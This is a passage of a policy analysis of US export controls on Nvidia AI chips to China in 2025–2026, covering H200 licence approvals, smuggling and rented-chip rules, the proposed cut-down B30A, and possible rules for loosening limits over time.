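Few of the chips that Washington approved have reached Chinese data centres. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The investment blogger Mark divides the approvals into 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (2026). A blog is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with the committee's total. If BIS held Nvidia to the 50 per cent cap, Americans must have bought at least 1.16 million H200s.

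The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China. The four companies account for over 30 per cent of approvals (272,000 of 879,000), but the records do not show who received chips. They mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

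Reuters reported in May 2026 that no H200s had arrived. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible that month even though more buyers had licences. Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people. If "several" means five, they received about 50,000 chips, less than a tenth of the H200s that BIS had approved by May.

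Many more seem to be held in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already passed the American controls. Beijing is holding them back even though Chinese technology companies want them.

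That stockpile seems too large for the sales in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, which would be only $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At a more realistic $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the two sources may have overstated its size. Kessler's testimony in July makes large sales in earlier quarters a less likely explanation.

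Kress announced the halt in shipments on 17 November without saying whether it was permanent, but Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no sales of the halted chips. Nvidia later told Reuters that its licences had come with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

Even the full Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s would be small beside current American purchases. By TPP, it equals about 158,000 B300s, while the roughly 72,000 Rubin chips that Nvidia reportedly ships each month equal 168,000.

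### The effective lag

The legal lag compares the frontier chip with the best chip China is allowed to buy. But Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they are not allowed to buy, some smuggled into China and others rented from data centres abroad. The effective lag, which compares the frontier chip with the best chips these developers use, is therefore shorter. The table shows how much shorter it is in December 2026.

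| Chip in use | Architectures behind Rubin | Months since Americans could buy a faster chip | Rubin's TPP relative to this chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2 | about 24 | 8.8 |
| GB200 | 1 | 12 to 20 | 3.5 |
| B300 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.3 |

A Chinese developer with B300s has chips only months behind those of its American competitors. How much this matters depends on how many it has. A few hundred smuggled Blackwells would be useful for experiments but too few to train a frontier model, and they would barely change China's total computing power.

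Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis on 4 December, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The firm compares the number of chips leaving the countries that make them with the number it can find in data centres outside China. It has consistently found many more chips leaving than arriving, and concludes that a large share of the missing chips are in China.

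Nanos and colleagues cite customs records as public support for this. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap is innocent in itself. Chinese customs officers record where a product was made, while Taiwanese officers record where it is going next, so a server that passes through a third country appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can sell freely to China under US rules.

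The prices are better evidence. Trade through two intermediary countries implies an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than ordinary servers cost. The average rose steeply in 2026 and exceeded the average for servers going to the United States, where customers buy many AI servers. Such prices are difficult to explain unless many of the servers contained AI chips.

These records support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts, however. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server held eight chips and drew between 10.2 kilowatts (an H200 server) and 15.1 kilowatts (a B300 server), the total would be about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, which outsiders cannot easily check.

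Gigawatts are also an imprecise measure of computing power. At the same power per server, 1.5 gigawatts could run about 800,000 B300s or 1.2 million H200s, but those H200s would have the same total TPP as about 310,000 B300s. If the estimate includes power for cooling, both chip counts would be lower.

Some Nvidia chips have certainly been smuggled into China. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, acknowledged this to lawmakers in early December, according to Mark. The scale is much less certain, but if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smuggling has given China far more computing power than the licensed H200s that reached its internet companies. Fifty thousand of those H200s would draw only about 0.06 gigawatts.

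### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

SemiAnalysis's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November 2026, US licensing mostly depended on where a chip was going and who was acquiring it. A Chinese developer that could not import Blackwell chips could still pay a foreign cloud company to run its work on thousands of them. For training, this is nearly as good as owning the chips, though the developer has to send its data abroad and can lose access if the rules change.

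Some Chinese companies may also have acquired Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. BIS has required licences for sales to such subsidiaries since 2023. In January 2025 it moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. This raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwells without licences (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS said that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, but it did not make data centres stop using chips they might have received without a licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

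BIS extended its controls to rented chips on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

The rule applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster puts at a total TPP of 12 million. That threshold is low, equal to 200 B300s, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A company renting the equivalent of DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which had a total TPP of about 32 million, would be well over it today. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share their resources through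 a network. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, fewer chips are needed to exceed it as chips get faster, and 86 Rubins are enough.

According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

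The rule's other licence requirement, for shipments to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, mainly targets smuggling. It does not cover chips going to American-owned companies there if the exporter reports them. Both requirements are in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

How much the effective lag grows will depend on the licences. BIS promises to review applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so it could let much of the renting continue. Companies' first reactions suggest they expect it to be strict. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Lenders have reportedly paused financing for such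 projects, and some data centre operators that had signed up Chinese customers are trying to sell their chips.

A strict policy would still leave Chinese developers with some access to Blackwell. It could not remove smuggled chips already running in China. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

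## The cut-down Blackwell chips proposed for China

Chinese developers have got access to Blackwell chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell China a weakened version. The best-known design, the B30A, would reportedly have had half the performance of a B300 at less than half the price. A Chinese company could have matched an American B300 cluster for about 24 per cent more money. The White House blocked the chip in November 2025, and there is no sign that it had approved a similar one by early December 2026.

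### Ways to cut a chip down

Nvidia can weaken a chip by removing a processor die, switching off some cores (the small units on the die that do arithmetic), fitting less or slower memory, or slowing the links to other chips. Each change lowers some measures of performance but not others.

| Change | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one of two dies | Falls by half | No change | Falls by half | B30A |
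| Switch off cores | Falls | Falls | No change | H20 |
| Fit less or slower memory | No change | No change | Falls | RTX 6000D |
| Slow the links | No change | No change | No change | H800 |

The B300 has two dies and eight stacks of memory. Removing one die also removes four stacks, so arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth all fall by half. The smaller chip is also cheaper to make.

Nvidia made the H20 by switching off cores on a full Hopper die. This lowered both TPP and density, but Nvidia had to manufacture a whole die to sell 15 per cent of its performance.

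Cutting memory mainly hurts inference and doesn't change a chip's TPP, though US officials have at times limited memory bandwidth separately. Slower links between chips mainly hurt large training clusters, and they have not helped Nvidia win approval since October 2023.

### The reported parts

Almost everything public about the B30A goes back to one Reuters report of August 2025, which relied on unnamed people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* lists the rumoured specifications as one die, 144 gigabytes of memory in four stacks, 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 7,500 trillion FP4 operations per second. Blackwood describes the same design in *Nvidia's new B30A chip*, but also relies on the Reuters report, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

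Nvidia never published specifications. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware only that the company evaluates "a variety of products for our roadmap". The White House's refusal is better evidence that Nvidia wanted to sell such a chip, but it doesn't confirm any of the numbers.

The design makes commercial sense. Adamson and colleagues point out that Nvidia would hardly need to change its existing chips and could move production between the B30A and the B300 as demand shifted. According to Tom's Hardware, a one-die chip can also use an older and cheaper TSMC packaging method than the two-die Blackwells need. Earlier rumours called the part the B300A and described it as a general-market product.

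The B30A would be about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 in FP8, rather than the 2.5 times that the rumoured figure in Tom's Hardware implies. Tom's Hardware lists the B30A at 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second and the H100 at about 2,000 trillion, but only the B30A figure appears to include the speed-up from sparsity. Without sparsity, the B30A would reach 2,500 trillion, half of a B300's dense speed.

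The links between B30A chips are also uncertain. Blackwood writes that the B30A keeps NVLink, but Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia might reduce the number of connections to prevent customers from linking large groups of chips. Adamson and colleagues expected Nvidia to offer the chip in both 8-chip servers and 72-chip racks.

There is less evidence for a chip called the B30. Adamson and colleagues cite a press report that Nvidia had shown the US government a B30 with 80 per cent of the performance of a standard Blackwell chip. The B30 may be the B30A under another name. If "standard" meant the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the B30 would have a TPP of 28,800, close to the 30,000 estimated for the B30A. If it meant the B300, the B30 would be a much stronger chip, with a TPP of 48,000.

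The RTX 6000D is a smaller product, derived from a workstation graphics card and intended for inference and professional graphics. It uses the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, which has a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. Blackwood explains that Nvidia chose this figure to stay just under the 1,400 limit the US imposed in April 2025. The card has about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so it would be a poor substitute for the H20 in running large models. According to Adamson and colleagues, Chinese regulators soon banned purchases of both products, which suggests that the RTX 6000D had reached the market.

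Nvidia may have developed other cards for China since then. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, buying "compliant cards" and renting abroad, were both running short. The article's photograph shows an RTX Pro 5500 workstation card. The photograph is only weak evidence of which cards Chinese companies are buying, and the card would be in a lower class than the B30A.

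### The B30A against the limits

The B30A's estimated TPP is 30,000, half that of the B300.

| Chip or limit | TPP | B30A's TPP relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing threshold for dense chips | 1,600 | 18.8 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 12.7 |
| Main licensing threshold | 4,800 | 6.3 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 1.4 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 0.5 |
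| Rubin | about 140,000 | 0.2 |

Removing a die would not have helped the B30A pass the density test. If the remaining die were about the size of the H100's, the chip's performance density would be about 37, more than six times the limit of 5.92, so the 1,600 threshold would apply. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which depended on a political decision.

The B30A is also above the ceiling that BIS set in January 2026. Its bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is well below the limit of 6,500, but its TPP is 43 per cent too high. The excess comes entirely from FP4. In FP8, the chip's TPP would be 20,000 (2,500 × 8), just under the ceiling. Nvidia could therefore meet the performance limit by slowing or disabling FP4 alone, but the rule's cap on export volume would still exclude a chip made only for China.

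Comparing TPPs overstates the B30A's lead over the H200, which Washington approved. The H200 has 79 per cent of the B30A's FP8 speed and 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. A Chinese company running models in FP8 might do as well with one H200 as with one B30A. The B30A's advantages are its FP4 circuits and its lower price relative to its speed.

By December 2026, a single cut-down Blackwell chip would not have been close to the frontier. If the US had approved the chip then, American customers' lead in TPP would have fallen from 8.8-fold to about 4.7-fold, still wider than the gap the H200 decision left in January.

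### What an equal cluster would cost

A buyer would need two B30As to match one B300. Adamson and colleagues used reported prices of $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300. At those prices, two B30As would cost $45,000, or $8,000 less than one B300.

Most of that saving disappears when the cost of the servers is included. No server prices were available, so Adamson and colleagues estimated them from older products. An 8-chip H200 server cost about 10 times as much as one H200, and an 8-chip H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. These multiples give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, which is 55 per cent of the B300 price. In effect, they assume that the other parts of a server cost about $110,000 with either chip, so a buyer who uses two B30A servers in place of one B300 server pays for those parts twice.

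Networking costs double with the number of chips, as in the H200 estimate. For energy, Adamson and colleagues again relied on the older chips. An H200 server draws 2.4 times as much power as an H20 server, and if the same is true here, two B30A servers use about 0.8 times as much energy as one B300 server. With the B300 cluster's cost split as before (71 for servers, 19 for networking and 10 for energy), the equal B30A cluster costs:

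Servers: 71 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 78

Networking: 19 × 2 = 38

Energy: 10 × 0.8 = 8

Total ≈ 124

A given budget would therefore buy about 81 per cent as much computing power in B30As as in B300s (100 ÷ 124), even though each B30A has half the performance of a B300.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other parts of each server at the cost implied above.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of an equal B30A cluster (B300 cluster = 100) |
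|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| B30A costs $15,000 | 108 |
| B30A costs $28,100, because Nvidia passes on a 25 per cent tariff | 136 |
| B300 costs $45,000 | 135 |
| Each B30A needs half as much networking as a B300 | 105 |
| Each B30A draws half as much power as a B300 | 126 |

The assumption about energy is the weakest, but it hardly affects the result. The H20 is a whole die with most of its speed removed, so it is a poor guide to the power use of half a Blackwell. Tom's Hardware guessed 700 watts for the B30A and 1,400 for the B300. Those figures would raise the total only to 126.

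Networking accounts for 19 of the 24 extra points. A chip that does half the work may not need a full-sized network connection. If it needed only half of one, most of the premium would disappear.

The B30A's price is the other large influence on the total, with each additional $1,000 per chip adding about 2 points. The premium would disappear at about $11,000 per chip, roughly the price of an H20. Nvidia would set the price and could afford a low one because the chip needs only half the silicon and memory of a B300. The buyer's cost therefore depends partly on how Nvidia cuts the chip down. If Nvidia switched off half of a B300's cores and charged full price, a cluster that matched a B300 cluster's arithmetic speed would cost nearly twice as much, though it would have twice the memory bandwidth.

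Newer prices imply a slightly lower premium. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million per server in November 2026, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000, somewhat above the assumed $530,000. With a B30A server still at $293,000, the total would be between 107 and 119. But a memory shortage in 2026 would probably have made the B30A more expensive too.

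The H200's premium rises from about 50 per cent in FP8 to more than 300 per cent in FP4, but the B30A's would stay at 24 per cent because that chip also supports FP4. An American developer who mastered FP4 training would gain a large advantage over a Chinese competitor using H200s, but no advantage over one using B30As.

These totals compare peak performance. Adamson and colleagues expected the two clusters to achieve similar shares of their peak, since both chips have the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. This seems reasonable for most training, but less certain for the largest clusters, where twice as many chips have to exchange results, and for fast inference if Nvidia limited the B30A to groups of eight.

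### The case for and against selling it

Nvidia's main argument, which Blackwood attributes to company officials, is that Chinese developers are less likely to move to competitors such as Huawei if they stay on Nvidia's hardware and software. Nvidia also has a financial interest, since China provided 13 per cent of its revenue in the fiscal year before the B30A reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a broader argument to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that the country should always have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. A half-strength Blackwell could satisfy these principles now that American companies are buying Rubin.

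The argument about Huawei assumes that each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip. Adamson and colleagues answer that Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so B30As would add to China's total. In October 2025 they estimated that China would produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equal to 55,000 B300s. They also cited estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's AI dies worked, compared with probably 60 to 80 per cent of Blackwell dies. These were forecasts based largely on models of factory capacity, so Huawei may have done better or worse since.

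Beijing also protects Huawei's market. Blackwood notes that state-owned data centres must buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. Huawei would therefore keep much of its revenue even if B30As were on sale. Nvidia's argument is stronger on software, because programmers who have built their systems around Nvidia chips have less reason to help Huawei fix its less reliable tools. That effect would take years to appear and is hard to measure.

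Events in 2026 have weakened both sides' arguments. Adamson and colleagues expected China's restrictions on Nvidia imports to be short-lived or to shrink, because domestic factories could not meet demand. A year later, Beijing was still holding back H200s. If it treated B30As the same way, they would neither take sales from Huawei nor do much for Chinese AI companies. Adamson and colleagues also suggested that Beijing might be refusing weaker chips to press Washington to offer the B30A, in which case approving that chip would have ended the restrictions. Beijing's treatment of the H200 does not rule this out, because Beijing would have been holding out for the B30A.

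Chinese companies want Blackwell. In 2025 some told reporters privately that the B30A would be a good deal at the expected price. Ferreira's black-market prices show that, without a legal supply, buyers will pay five or six times the American price for a smuggled server. A premium of 24 or even 50 per cent would not deter them. Adamson and colleagues add that the Chinese government could easily cover the premium with subsidies.

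When factories are full, every two B30As made for China mean roughly one B300 fewer for other buyers, because both models use the same kinds of die and memory. Adamson and colleagues made this argument conditionally, because they did not know whether supply would be tight in 2026. Supply has been tight. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global Market Intelligence as finding that chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers have all struggled to keep up with demand. The B30A's cheaper packaging would ease only part of the competition for manufacturing capacity and memory.

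The B30A would also give China much more computing power per die than earlier export chips did. It and the H20 each use one large die, but the B30A has nearly 13 times the TPP. This makes it a better product for Nvidia, which would not have to waste most of a die, but a greater concern for anyone who wants to limit China's total computing power.

The harm from sales would depend on how many chips China bought. A hundred thousand B30As would match the performance of 50,000 B300s, or about nine days of Nvidia's reported Rubin shipments in late 2026. The estimate that B30A exports would cut the US lead in new computing power to less than fourfold assumes China buys about a quarter of Nvidia's planned output. A firm limit on the number of chips would therefore protect the US lead better than halving each chip's performance, if officials kept to the limit when Nvidia and Beijing asked for more.

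### The refusals and the defence bill

Trump first raised the idea in public in August 2025, when he said he might make a deal on a Blackwell that was worse than the standard one: "take 30% to 50% off of it". He did not specify a chip or a measure, and the result depends on both. Taking 30 to 50 per cent off the TPP of a B300 leaves 30,000 to 42,000, and the B30A is at the bottom of that range. The same cut to a B200 leaves 18,000 to 25,200. Under the ceiling that BIS later adopted, a B300 with any cut in this range would not qualify for the easier review, and a B200 would need a cut of about 42 per cent.

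Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government was discussing sales with Nvidia and said the decision was up to the president, according to Blackwood. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, ABC News reports. The White House refused the B30A the following month, and in December Trump approved the H200 instead.

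The administration held to this position in late 2026. On 21 November, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statements that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. On 29 November, a reporter asked Trump whether China should have access to Blackwell products, and he replied, "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell" (Times of Oman, *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips*, 2026).

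That answer leaves some room for a weaker chip. In August 2025 Trump also ruled out a deal on the full Blackwell, but floated a reduced one in the same remarks. He did not present the refusal as permanent, either. Earlier in November he had said he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

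Congress may take the decision away from him. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. He had not signalled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

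The measures have support from both parties. At the hearing with Huang that day, Scott said the door to sending advanced chips to China "must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law. However, Nvidia got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill with help from the White House.

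As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and its definition of "Blackwell-class" will determine whether the ban covers chips like the B30A. A ban on the whole architecture would cover every cut-down version, but a performance limit set near the TPP of a B200 or B300 might leave out a half-strength chip. BIS could then allow that chip by raising its own ceiling, unless Congress used its 30 days to block the licence.

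## Rules that would let newer chips through over time

President Trump refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China now, but says he would allow it in two or three years, when the company has something better. If Washington treated every generation this way, China could buy faster chips over time, but they would always be older than Nvidia's best.

Such a pattern is a ratchet, in which the newest exportable generation moves up as newer chips appear and does not move back, so the gap stays within a range. A single loosening looks the same on the day of the decision, but it raises the limit only once. The gap then widens again with Nvidia's next release, as happened when Rubin followed the H200 decision.

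### Whether the record shows a ratchet

A ratchet needs at least two upward steps, each following a new frontier chip, with no lasting reversal between them. Since 2022 US officials have taken one such step, in January 2026, when the H200 replaced the H20 as the best exportable chip. TPP rose nearly sevenfold, but both are Hopper chips. Nvidia first sold China a Hopper chip, the H800, in spring 2023, so the newest exportable generation has been Hopper for more than three years, while the frontier has advanced two generations.

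Officials' stated reasons are better evidence than their decisions that newer chips will be allowed over time. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth-best". By spring 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). *Acceleration or Autonomy?* (Wang and Delach) calls this approach "strategic obsolescence". Every chip eventually passes a test based on how far it trails the frontier. Officials approved the H200 after Blackwell had replaced it, and Rubin has now replaced Blackwell.

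So far they have not applied the same reasoning to Blackwell. Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration had not granted it by mid-November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). The refusal of the B30A, the new licence requirement for rented chips and the ban Congress is considering point towards tighter controls.

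Part of the tightening stems from a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. News broke in November that he had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule on rented chips as the first policy response to the scandal. Lawmakers and advocates also expected the scandal to help the chip bills pass, according to *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Pressure from the scandal may fade sooner than if it came from a settled view of China.

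Nvidia's halt in H200 shipments is weaker evidence against a ratchet, because the US limit did not change and Beijing was restricting imports at the time.

It is also early to expect a second loosening. Trump approved the H200 about a year after American customers could first buy a GB200. Rubin began shipping in volume in autumn 2026, so the same interval would put a decision on Blackwell in autumn 2027. The US has loosened its rules once so far, and its rationale would lead to further loosening if officials kept applying it.

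### Four ways to set the limit

Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies. That year Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, announced that the United States would instead seek "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them. A moving limit would return US policy to the older aim.

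This section compares four rules: a fixed performance threshold, a fixed delay, a fixed fraction of the frontier chip, and a limit tied to what China makes in quantity. The gap here is the frontier chip's performance per dollar divided by the exportable chip's. Suppose frontier performance per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is g^t times its starting level.

Under a fixed threshold the exportable chip does not improve, so the gap grows without limit:

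gap = starting gap × g^t

Under a delay of L years, the best exportable chip is the frontier chip of L years ago. Its price-performance is g^(t − L) times the starting level, and the time t cancels:

gap = g^t ÷ g^(t − L) = g^L

If the exportable chip must offer a fixed fraction f of the frontier chip's price-performance, the gap is constant at 1 ÷ f. If it must match Chinese chips, whose price-performance grows by a factor h each year, the result depends on which side improves faster:

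gap = starting gap × (g ÷ h)^t

In the table, frontier price-performance doubles every two years (g ≈ 1.41), Chinese chips improve by 20 per cent a year, and every rule starts with a gap of 2.

| Rule | Gap at the start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Two-year delay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the frontier's price-performance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Match to Chinese chips | 2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

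The value of g depends on the number format. At Epoch AI's prices, a GB300 gives 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 and about 1.55 times as much FP8 speed. The H100 is two and a half to three years older, so g is about 1.36 a year in TPP and 1.17 in FP8. A two-year delay would then hold the gap at about 1.85 times in TPP but only 1.4 times in FP8, which is a modest handicap.

**Fixed threshold.** BIS has used fixed thresholds, which are easy to check on a datasheet, since 2022. It lowered them in 2023 and eased them for some chips in 2026. A limit on TPP alone would still let price-performance improve. Newer designs fit more performance onto each square millimetre, so Nvidia could make a chip with the H200's TPP from less silicon each year and sell it for less. The January 2026 rule prevents this indirectly, because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States and ties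 the export volume to American sales. The gap would grow as the formula predicts only if BIS kept those conditions or added a limit on performance density.

Under a **fixed delay**, the gap would fluctuate around its average because Nvidia releases chips at intervals. With one release a year and an 18-month delay, the exportable chip would alternate between one and two releases behind.

A rule that counted generations instead of years would loosen as Nvidia released generations faster. Nvidia used to take two or three years per generation and now takes about one, so "two generations behind" once meant around five years and now means two. If g stayed at 1.41, the gap would shrink from a factor of 5.7 to a factor of 2 without any change to the rule. Nvidia also decides what to call a generation. SemiAnalysis considers Rubin a small change to Blackwell, but it would count as a full generation.

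A rule that allows exports after a set number of years must also define when the delay starts. The H200 came out in 2024 but uses the H100's processor die, which dates from 2022. If the delay ran from each product's release, the H200 would count as a 2024 chip even though its processor was two years older, and the rule would be stricter than it appears. It could also be looser than it appears if Nvidia sold a new die under an old product name.

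A **fixed fraction** rule would let Nvidia export chips with a set share of its frontier chips' performance. Trump suggested one in August 2025, when he spoke of a Blackwell with "30% to 50%" taken off. Officials can fix a chip's performance much more easily than its performance per dollar. The B30A would have had half the performance of a B300, but at the reported prices, a B30A cluster matching the performance of a B300 cluster would have cost only about 24 per cent more. The rule would also let Nvidia export a weakened version of each new generation on the day of its release, with the new number formats and memory.

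**A limit tied to Chinese production.** In August 2025 the House select committee on China proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would rise as China mass-produces better chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan made a similar proposal in April 2026. Their limit would let Nvidia match China's latest widely available chips and so compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit from faster American progress. It would ignore prototypes, so Beijing couldn't raise the limit by showing off a chip that its factories can't produce in volume.

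When Phillips-Robins and Tan wrote, this rule would have excluded the H200, because Huawei did not plan to match that chip before the last quarter of 2027. The rule would therefore have been stricter than the current limit for at least another year and a half, although they present it as a policy for an administration that wants to export.

The gap would narrow if Chinese chips improved faster than Nvidia's. If they improved by 60 per cent a year and the table's other assumptions held, it would fall from 2 to about 1.2 in four years. But by then China would be making its own chips that were nearly as good, so a stricter American limit would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales.

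All four rules concern the quality of a chip, but a buyer can make up for lower quality by buying more chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore also cap sales to keep total US computing power, counting all installed chips, at about eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee, would allow exports only while that ratio is at least 10 to 1.

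The ratio is hard to measure. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it between 9 and 12 at present, a range that includes Moolenaar's cut-off, so sales could be legal or illegal depending on which estimate officials chose. They also object to his plan for a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies, because an error would let through or block a year's worth of orders, and any chips wrongly let through would stay in use for years after the correction.

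The January rule, which caps sales to China at half of American sales, is easier to administer but looser. If BIS extended the cap to each new generation and China bought its full allowance, China would receive one unit of each approved chip for every two that American users bought. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider that too generous and would tighten the cap as the approved chips improve.

### What Trump and Huang have proposed

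Trump told Fox News in Shenzhen that in two or three years he would tell Nvidia, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else" (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*). His timetable combines a fixed delay with the condition that a newer chip exists.

The delay would be longer than the one he applied to the H200, which he approved in December 2025, 21 months after its release. Two to three years from November 2026, the B300 will be roughly three and a half to four and a half years old. With g at 1.36, the frontier chip would by then offer about three to four times the B300's TPP per dollar.

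Trump's term ends in January 2029, so only the first two months of that window fall within it. He acknowledged this when he said "if I were here". Beijing and Nvidia can learn from his remarks how he thinks about old chips, but the remarks don't bind the next president.

Huang's version would let newer chips through sooner. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that American companies should get each new generation first, but that Nvidia should be free to sell older generations around the world. He did not say how old, according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). Blackwell became a previous generation when Rubin started shipping, so his principle, read literally, would let Nvidia sell full B300s to China today, leaving a TPP gap of only 2.3-fold.

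Four Republican senators challenged him, on different grounds:

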